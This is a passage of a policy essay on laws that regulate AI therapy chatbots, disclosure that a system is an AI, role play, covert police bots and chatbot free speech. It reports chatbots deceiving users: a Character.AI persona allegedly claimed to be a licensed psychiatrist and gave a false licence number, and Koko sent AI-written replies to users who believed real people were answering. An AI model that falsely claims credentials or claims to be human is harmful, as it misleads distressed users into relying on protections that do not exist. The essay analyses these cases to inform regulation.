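Suppose a company turns Jane into an app called "Jane, your stress coach" and advertises "small habits for busy weeks". Jane suggests that Ruth, who is going through a divorce, write down tomorrow's tasks before bed. Each row of the table shows whether the law or bill would apply if the company changed one feature of the app and kept the others the same.

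| Change to the app | California AB 489 | Tennessee SB 1580 | Illinois HB 1806 | Nevada AB 406 | Pennsylvania HB 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not |
| The name becomes "Jane, AI psychologist" | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| The advert becomes "Everything a therapist does, for $10 a month" | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
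| One reply becomes "This is depression. Let's start treating it tonight." | No | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Probably |

The new name triggers nearly all the laws, because Illinois and Nevada restrict what companies advertise as well as what their systems do. It is also the easiest thing for the company to avoid. The new advert claims that Jane can do a therapist's job, which is enough to trigger Tennessee's title law. California's title law concerns implying that someone holds a licence, which the advert doesn't clearly do.

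When Ruth writes that she hasn't slept properly for a month, Jane could answer, "That sounds exhausting," as any friend would, and suggest that she see her doctor. Neither remark would change the legal answers much. But "This is depression" is a diagnosis and "Let's start treating it tonight" offers treatment, both of which Illinois reserves for licensed professionals. In Nevada, the company could argue that Jane improvised and that nobody "specifically programmed" it to treat depression. A single reply would be weak evidence against that argument, but a system prompt telling Jane to run a six-week course of therapy would refute it.

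Illinois law might already cover the app. Jane's advice on bedtime habits could "improve" Ruth's mental health, and the product is meant to help her cope with stress. Read literally, the definition would also cover a human running coach who promised clients a calmer mind, so a court would probably read it more narrowly. The company could also rely on the exemption for self-help materials, although the chatbot, unlike a book, answers Ruth's questions about her marriage.

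Elsewhere, a careful company can keep the word "coach", advertise modestly and train Jane not to diagnose. Ruth could then spend an hour a night telling it about the divorce, and none of the title laws would apply. A human coach could lawfully listen to her too, so this isn't obviously a loophole. But a human coach has a limited number of clients and may notice that one of them is getting worse, while Jane could have a million clients, possibly with nobody at the company reading their messages.

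Enforcement is also harder when a chatbot doesn't name a profession. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences pointed out that SB 903 would have given jurisdiction to the "appropriate licensing board". If a chatbot offered restricted services without presenting them as, say, marriage therapy or clinical counselling, the case might belong to the Board of Behavioral Sciences, the Medical Board, the psychology board or the nursing board. AB 489 uses almost the same phrase. No health board licenses stress coaches, so a complaint about one might not belong to any of them.

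A second Pennsylvania bill shows how hard it is to close the gap with broader wording. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *HB2175* (2026) defines a chatbot partly by whether a reasonable person would believe it can provide information to help someone "manage a situation or treat a condition". This would cover the coaching app, because stress at work is a situation. But it would also cover a chatbot that helps people rebook a cancelled train, where rules written for therapy make little sense. A better definition might cover any product that invites people to discuss emotional distress over several conversations, whatever title it uses. The duties could then include preparing for a crisis and telling users whether any professional oversees the service.

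### Which human would Jane be?

New York's S7263 would apply the function test to several professions, including law, medicine and therapy. *New York Senate Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots* (El-Yaouti, 2026) reports that the bill was on the State Senate's floor calendar by 9 March 2026. Its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, who also introduced New York's law on chatbot features for minors, said that no law stopped a language model from claiming to be a lawyer or a licensed therapist and then advising people as one.

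The bill would do much more than stop such claims. Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also runs an AI company, criticises it in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). The bill would make a chatbot's operator liable for damages for letting the chatbot give a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would break the rules on unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The operator would be liable even if the chatbot did not claim a licence or hide that it was an AI.

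Roberts's main objection to the bill's drafting is that it compares the chatbot with a human. New York's existing rule makes it unlawful for "any natural person" to practise law without admission to the profession. The bill does not change that rule, and courts would have to imagine that the chatbot is a natural person. Roberts calls this a legal fiction and thinks legislators should write a standard for AI systems instead.

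The fiction is less strange than he suggests, because courts often have to imagine what a reasonable person would have done, and Nevada's law on therapy already relies on a similar comparison. But S7263 doesn't specify which human a court should imagine. Suppose Ruth asks her general-purpose assistant, also called Jane, whether she can keep the house after the divorce. Hardly anyone would say a friend was practising law by telling her over coffee that she probably could. But it would look very much like practising law if a stranger opened an office, invited the public in and gave hundreds of people a day the same answer about their own houses. Jane talks like the friend but has as many customers as the stranger.

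A licence also depends on facts about a person, such as exams passed and admission to the profession. No chatbot can have such a record, so a court would presumably imagine an unlicensed human every time. The bill would then treat a tool a lawyer uses to draft a letter the same way as an app that advises Ruth at midnight. Roberts objects to this too, and an exception for supervised professional use would fix it.

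His complaint about vagueness is partly right. The bill doesn't define "substantive" or explain what it means for an operator to "permit" an answer, so an operator can't tell whether it would be liable for a reply it had tried to prevent. But the bill doesn't prohibit all substantive information. If a human could lawfully tell Ruth which court handles divorces, Jane could too. This comparison with a human is hard to apply, but it narrows the bill considerably.

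Roberts also notes that the bill exempts developers who license their models to other companies. The disclosure laws in California and the EU exempt them too. He would prefer a narrow law against falsely claiming to have a licence or that a professional has reviewed the advice, and against using protected titles in misleading ways. The ban on false claims of professional review would be a useful addition to a title law. But his proposal wouldn't apply to a chatbot that gave Ruth disastrous advice while admitting that it was an unlicensed chatbot.

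Virginia legislators have considered a longer list in HB 669, which, according to MultiState, would bar chatbots from services including dentistry, veterinary medicine and landscape architecture. The harm that poor advice can do varies widely across that list, from a few dead shrubs to a death from a missed infection. It would make more sense to choose the professions by that harm than by whether the state licenses them.

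### False credentials and missing therapists

There is good evidence that chatbots claim credentials they don't have. Vox's *California’s new plan to stop AI from claiming to be your therapist* describes a Character.AI "psychologist" that presented itself as a human professional to a user who said their parents were abusive. Pennsylvania has sued the company, accusing it of falsely claiming that a chatbot was a licensed physician, according to KYW Newsradio's *AI health care regulation bill advances out of Pennsylvania House committee*. The allegation fits Diep's finding that models given a medical persona readily invent medical training. In April 2026, more than three months after AB 489 took effect, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) noted continuing concerns about chatbots claiming to be doctors and psychologists.

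Complaints to licensing boards are a poor guide to how often this happens. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences had received only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year. Its examples all concerned human therapists. One had used AI to write notes without consent, another had pasted a client's identifying details into an AI system, and a third had used AI to guide a session. Even people who discover that a chatbot has deceived them may not think to complain to a licensing board about software.

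A client who believes that an AI system is a licensed therapist may rely on protections that don't exist. A licence means that someone has checked the therapist's training and can take the licence away. Licensed therapists also have duties. The Pennsylvania House Democrats point out that AI tools, unlike counsellors, are not "mandated reporters", whom the law obliges to report certain dangers.

The case for access to AI therapy starts with the shortage of therapists. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, which argues for SB 903, says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. For someone who can't find or afford a therapist, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada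 could deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. The foundation favours free markets, and the therapists' associations that backed these laws have an interest in limiting competition, so neither side's position is strong evidence for or against the laws.

Some chatbots can help under controlled conditions. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, a generative chatbot built for therapy by a team at Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations for safety. Symptoms improved more among those who used Therabot. This finding is useful for people whose only alternative is to wait, but it doesn't show whether Therabot is as good as a human therapist, or how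 much of the benefit came from getting any attention at all. Nor does it show that a coaching app that puts a friendly persona on a general-purpose model would work as well.

The harms are serious too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) refers to "tragic outcomes" after companion chatbots purported to give therapeutic advice. But a complete ban treats dangerous systems the same as carefully built ones, which trials like the one of Therabot suggest can be useful. It may even favour the worse product, because the Nevada law clearly covers a company that openly builds and tests a therapy chatbot but may not cover a general-purpose assistant that people use for the same purpose.

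The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Documented lies about credentials justify a title law, which does patients almost no harm because they keep their access to help when Jane stops calling itself a psychologist. A function ban requires evidence that the advice itself leaves users worse off than they would otherwise be. Until such evidence exists, legislators could let chatbots offer treatment under conditions such as a trial of the actual product, a way to reach a human in a crisis, and company liability for harm. The ban on licensed therapists using AI between sessions has the weakest justification, because their patients already have a professional to turn to.

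### When an AI admits that it is an AI

Saying "I am an AI" corrects the belief that a human is replying, but not false beliefs about qualifications. An AI that discloses what it is can therefore still pass as a therapist in the sense that matters most to a patient. Suppose the stress app tells Ruth, "I'm an AI therapist. Over the next eight weeks we'll treat your anxiety." Ruth knows that Jane is an AI, but she may still think that a regulator has approved the treatment, that a psychologist is checking her progress, and that what she writes is as confidential as it would be in a consulting room. Vox notes that federal medical privacy rules don't fully apply to mental health apps.

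AB 489's rule against implying that an AI is human wouldn't apply to that message, because Jane has said that it is an AI. Its rule on titles might apply, depending on whether "therapist" on its own implies a licence. Tennessee's law would probably apply if the company advertised Jane in the same words. HB 2100's disclosure would make little difference, since Ruth has already been told that Jane isn't human.

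In 2023 the mental health platform Koko announced that it had sent AI-written replies to thousands of users who thought they were talking to real people. Humans could edit the messages and pressed "send", while the platform promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you". A human was involved in every reply, so the deception was about who wrote it. Even AB 489 might not have covered this, because Koko promised users real people, not licensed ones.

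A useful notice would address the mistakes people are likely to make. Jane could say, "I'm an AI system. I'm not a licensed therapist, no therapist reads these messages, and they may not have the legal protection that therapy records do." If a therapist supervises the service, Jane could name that therapist. Operators would need to repeat the notice when the conversation turned to symptoms, because a user who signed up for help with time management had no reason to pay attention to it at sign-up. The experiments on warning labels suggest that people may still trust the advice, so the notice can't replace testing whether the advice is safe.

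S7263 is harsher, since an operator couldn't avoid liability by telling users they were dealing with a chatbot. Roberts objects that a system which openly denies being a lawyer isn't impersonating one. He is right about what "impersonating" means, but a defence to a charge of impersonation shouldn't automatically be a defence to a claim for harm. If a chatbot tells someone to suddenly stop taking a prescribed antidepressant, the advice is just as dangerous when the chatbot has disclosed what it is.

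## Fiction, role play and free speech

Whether a claim to be human deceives anyone depends on who hears it, whereas bad medical advice is dangerous whatever the patient believes about its source. If Jane, the dental practice's AI receptionist, tells a caller "I'm flesh and blood, same as you," the caller may well believe it, but a blacksmith in a video game can say the same words without misleading the player.

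To deceive someone is to give them a false belief by presenting something false as true. Pretence also involves saying false things, but both sides understand that they are make-believe. An actor playing a surgeon can claim twenty years of experience without deceiving the audience, because they know he is acting. Since deception and pretence can use identical words, a legislature has to distinguish them by what the audience understands rather than by a list of forbidden sentences.

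This test doesn't require anyone to decide whether software can intend to deceive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) take a similar approach to deepfakes, which are realistic but false AI-generated images, audio or video. Whether something is a deepfake depends partly on where people will see it and whether they expect it to be authentic. It can be a deepfake even if the person who publishes it didn't mean to mislead anyone.

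### Four characters and a psychiatrist

A blacksmith played by an AI in a video game deceives nobody as long as the player knows that no other human can join the game. In an online world where real people play some of the blacksmiths, the same dialogue could easily fool someone into thinking a person was speaking.

A language tutor is a slightly harder case. Suppose Ben, who is 14, practises his Italian by ordering lunch from Marco, an AI waiter who says that he has worked at the restaurant for eleven years and that the fish arrived this morning. Ben knows this is made up. But if Marco adds that diners in Rome must tip 20%, Ben may believe it, because he is using the app to learn about Italy. The pretence that Marco is a waiter doesn't extend to everything he says. If Ben asks in Italian whether Marco is a real person, he may only be practising the sentence, but the tutor can still step out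 of the role and answer, which takes a few seconds of the lesson.

Suppose Ben's aunt Ruth tells her companion, also called Jane, never to break character, even if she asks. Later she writes, "Are you real?" She may be playing along, or she may no longer be sure what Jane is. Her earlier instruction doesn't settle this, because she gave it when she knew that Jane was an AI. Jane should tell her the truth, because deceiving Ruth when she is sincerely asking is worse than spoiling a scene when she is playing along.

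The Commission's guidelines require disclosure whenever someone asks about a system's nature, with no exception for users who have told it to stay in character. But they leave the format open, so an operator could probably let Jane continue the story and display a clear notice next to the message identifying Jane as an AI.

A chatbot modelled on a dead relative can deceive someone who knows it is a chatbot. Suppose Ruth's father has died, and she gives a company his old messages and voice recordings. When the chatbot says "Proud of you, love," Ruth knows that her father isn't speaking. However, she may believe that he would have said it, which the chatbot can't establish. If it tells her that he always wanted her to sell the house, she may treat an invention as evidence of his wishes. If it phones his widow, who has dementia, she may hear his voice and think he is alive. A careful company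 would stop the chatbot from inventing wishes for him and from phoning other people.

A Pennsylvania lawsuit raises the same problem in a medical setting. According to the law firm Dechert, the state sued Character.AI's developer in May 2026 over "Emilie", a user-created character. Emilie allegedly offered to perform psychiatric assessments and claimed to have practised psychiatry for seven years. When someone asked whether it had a Pennsylvania licence, it allegedly said yes and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie more than 45,000 times by mid-April.

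Character.AI is full of invented characters, which supports the view that Emilie, the psychiatrist character, was fiction. A user who wants a hospital drama has no reason to object when a psychiatrist mentions medical school. But a user who asks about a licence in a particular state seems to want to know whether to trust the advice. At that point the character should have told the truth, even if most of its other users were enjoying a story.

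### Art, research and policing in Europe

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must label it. The Commission interprets the definition of a deepfake to include realistic people who never existed, so a video of an invented receptionist smiling behind her desk could count. A video of talking mice doesn't count, because nobody would take it for real.

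A lighter duty applies to deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The people responsible must still disclose the deepfake, but they may do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. If a film includes a digital replica of a dead actor, a notice before the opening scene should be enough, with no need for a label over the actor's face. A notice in the end credits would probably come too late, because viewers must be able to see the disclosure by the time they first encounter the deepfake.

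A mocking picture of a politician qualifies for the lighter duty if the satire is evident, but a teleshopping video with AI-generated customers does not. If a work is both informative and creative, the ordinary labelling rule applies. This makes sense because people who watch a documentary generally believe what they see.

The lighter duty covers images, audio and video, but not conversation. Article 50(1), on AI systems that talk to people, has no exception for fiction, so a character in an interactive novel must either be obviously an AI or come with a notice. The burden is small because the notice can appear before the story begins.

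Psychologists who use the Act's research exclusion to test whether people recognise a machine must still follow research ethics and data protection law. A separate exclusion for testing products before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a software company couldn't use it to have Jane answer real patients' calls unannounced for a month.

The exception for policing permits deception. An AI system doesn't have to disclose that it is an AI if the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The Commission's examples include an "AI-undercover agent". Public authorities other than the police can also use the exception. However, it doesn't apply to systems that the public can use to report crimes, so someone who reports a burglary to a police chatbot must be told that it is an AI.

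### Do covert police bots undermine the ban?

The main arguments for banning AI systems from passing as human concern fraud, manipulation and loss of trust. These arguments leave room for exceptions, such as police work, whereas a rule that such deception is always wrong would bind the police too. Many countries already let officers pose as children online to catch abusers. The suspect is then wrong about the officer's name, age and job. Replacing the officer with software adds one more false belief, and it may spare officers from reading appalling messages.

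The bigger change is scale. An officer who can manage ten such conversations has to choose targets carefully, but a bot could start ten thousand in an evening, mostly with people who had done nothing wrong, and keep some going for months. It might also talk people into crimes they would not otherwise have committed. This comes close to Dennett's fear that governments would use counterfeit people to manipulate citizens who could no longer trust strangers.

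The European Commission says the authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances of use and provide safeguards. But the law doesn't have to name specific AI systems if the activity it permits generally covers their use. Police might therefore argue that a power written for human officers also covers bots, even though no legislature had considered how many people a bot could contact.

The ban can make an exception for covert police bots if police must get approval for each target, keep complete records and tell the defence that a bot was involved. Without limits like these, the exception would permit the kind of mass deception the ban is meant to prevent.

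### Is a chatbot's output speech?

In the United States, even a well-drafted chatbot law could violate the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to limit or compel speech. A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is protected speech comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, the company argued that its chatbots' output was protected expression, like music, games or online forums. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports. But she held that the company could defend its users' right to receive that output. She compared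 the company to a beer seller who had challenged a law against selling beer to young men.

Courthouse News reported that Conway said language models are not speech, but the words it quotes from her don't go that far. She found that the company hadn't explained how a chatbot's output resembled other protected media. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* is scathing about her reasoning, and suggests that the company's lawyers probably took "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later.

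The defendants never got a ruling on a second attempt. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled suits in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. The free speech group FIRE had wanted a higher court to review the question immediately, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about a new medium can become defaults for decades. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts Conway's order with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested a chatbot's output could be expressive speech.

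The best argument for protecting chatbots' speech rests on the interests of the people who want to hear it. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that the government must justify restrictions on speech that people want to hear, even if the speaker has no constitutional rights. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, it would deprive users of political arguments, whether or not the software counts as a speaker.

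*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has never decided whether AI output is speech, and advises policymakers to assume strong protection. This is sensible because a state that relied on Conway's order could have its whole law struck down if a higher court disagreed. The table shows roughly how hard different rules would be to defend if AI output is speech.

| Rule | What the state does | Difficulty |
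|---|---|---|
| A chatbot must say that it is an AI at the start | Requires an undisputed fact | Fairly low |
| A chatbot may not claim to be human to sell something | Forbids a misleading sales claim | Fairly low |
| A chatbot may not claim to be human in any conversation | Forbids a false statement, even a harmless one | Higher |
| A chatbot must warn that companions damage mental health | Requires a disputed message | High |
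| A chatbot may not express opinions or emotions | Restricts speech because of its content | Very high, perhaps less so for children |

### Requiring a fact

The government generally can't make people express its views, but it has more freedom to make businesses disclose facts. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered an Ohio lawyer's advertisement that said clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Court let the state require the advertisement to mention that those clients might still owe court costs. Under that ruling, a state can require factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and aren't too burdensome.

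The statement "I'm an AI system" fits this rule well because it is true, short and undisputed. A notice that Jane isn't conscious would be harder to defend, because scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. Repeated reminders are more burdensome than one notice at the start. FIRE criticises New York's chatbot rules, including the duty to remind users that they are talking to an AI.

Courts have already blocked some more contentious messages. In November 2025 a federal judge stopped Colorado from making social media companies tell minors about the health effects of their platforms (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). The state has appealed. NetChoice (2026), the technology trade association that won the ruling, is also challenging a warning law in Minnesota. The fuller chatbot notice that Serena Oduro proposed, which would cover mental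 health risks and signs of dependence, could face a similar challenge.

Political speech gets especially strong protection. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked Montana's ban on undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). The part of California's BOT Act that covers bots seeking to influence votes may therefore be more vulnerable to legal challenge than the part about sales.

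A ban on claiming to be human is harder to defend if it covers lies that do no harm. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, partly because it applied even when the liar gained nothing. The BOT Act is probably easier to defend because it covers only sales and votes.

### Banning an opinion

A ban on opinions or expressions of emotion restricts speech because of its content. Courts usually presume that such a law is unconstitutional. The state must then show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary.

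On 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court made it harder to avoid this test by calling speech professional conduct. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, a counsellor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. Lower courts had treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. But *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the counsellor only talked to her clients, and the Supreme Court held that the ban restricted her speech based on the viewpoint it expressed. The vote was 8 to 1, according to the Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar*.

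The ruling doesn't automatically invalidate bans on AI therapy. A licence requirement for all therapy applies regardless of which views a therapist expresses. But a state could no longer assume that a judge would treat a chatbot's words as conduct merely because they were part of a treatment.

New York's S9051B, which restricts chatbot features for children, might be vulnerable for a similar reason. Its clause on opinions applies to any opinion, so it restricts content without favouring a side. The clause against misleading children about a chatbot's "non-sentient nature" looks more one-sided, because it lets Jane deny having feelings but might punish Jane for suggesting that the question is open. A ban on unsupported claims of feeling would be easier to defend if the law also banned unsupported denials.

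S9051B protects children, which helps the state but doesn't guarantee that it would win in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because the evidence of harm was too weak. New York has reasonable evidence that companion apps use emotional appeals to keep people from leaving, but much less evidence that a chatbot harms a child by saying which poem it prefers.

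As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged S9051B, New York's 2025 companion law or California's SB 243 in court. NetChoice sued New York on 13 November over a different law, which requires warning messages on websites (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It also sued over the state's restrictions on social media feeds for children (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*).

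The AI company xAI has challenged other kinds of AI laws. In March 2026 it failed to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. In Colorado, xAI, the state and the US Justice Department jointly asked to pause a case about a broad AI law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The pause did not decide whether the Colorado law is constitutional.

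### Proving your age to a chatbot

Under S9051B, Ruth must prove her age to use an assistant that remembers what she said about her divorce. People have long been able to read and write anonymously, and some would rather avoid a sensitive subject than identify themselves first. NetChoice makes a related objection to Vermont's law on website design for children, arguing that it would push websites to collect sensitive information from everyone, including adults (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*).

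Courts disagree about age checks. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Arkansas for Restrictive Social Media Laws* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites in June 2025. That ruling relied on the state's power to keep children from sexual material they have no right to see, a category in which few people would put an affectionate homework assistant.

A federal judge blocked Nebraska's age checks for social media in June 2026 because they would probably violate the rights of both users and companies, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). But in the same month a federal appeals court sided with Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, Masnick and Gellis criticise that decision and warn that age checks are spreading well beyond pornography.

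New York has some good answers. Ruth can still ask the restricted version about divorce law without proving her age. If she wants the full version, the law's privacy safeguards reduce the burden of an age check, but they don't eliminate it, because she has to trust a company to follow them before she can have the conversation she wants.

### Rules for a product

Regulators' strongest reply is that many of these rules concern how a company designs and sells a product. A state can ban a dangerous toy without violating the manufacturer's freedom of expression. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* argues that if a government may restrict a product or service in the physical world, it may also restrict its digital counterpart. Garcia's lawyers called Character.AI a "defective product", according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone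 in AI Accountability*.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes cases in which judges upheld some restrictions on what software does without deciding whether software is speech. In August 2026 a judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds, calling a personalised feed a "mirror" of the user's interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A chatbot that agrees with everything its user says is also a mirror to some extent, but unlike a feed, it writes new sentences.

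NetChoice replies that every stage of AI development involves editorial judgements that the First Amendment protects. A novel is also a product, and its publisher may well have designed it to keep people reading, but a state couldn't ban cliffhangers by calling them a design defect.

One way to separate the two kinds of rule is to ask whether a rule would still apply if the chatbot said something completely different. A two-hour daily limit applies whether Ben and Jane discuss heartbreak or the French Revolution, so it regulates the service. S9051B's limit on remembering personal information also mostly regulates the service. A ban on opinions applies only because of what Jane's sentences express, even if we call Jane a product.

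Consumer deception can justify some rules that do depend on Jane's words. If Ruth tries to cancel her subscription and Jane says, "I'll be so lonely without you," the company is using an unsupported claim about its product to keep a paying customer. States already regulate misleading sales claims, and this one could still harm Ruth even though she knows Jane is an AI. The case for regulation is much weaker when Jane tells Ben that it prefers his second poem to his first. He may learn something from the comparison, and the company isn't selling him anything.
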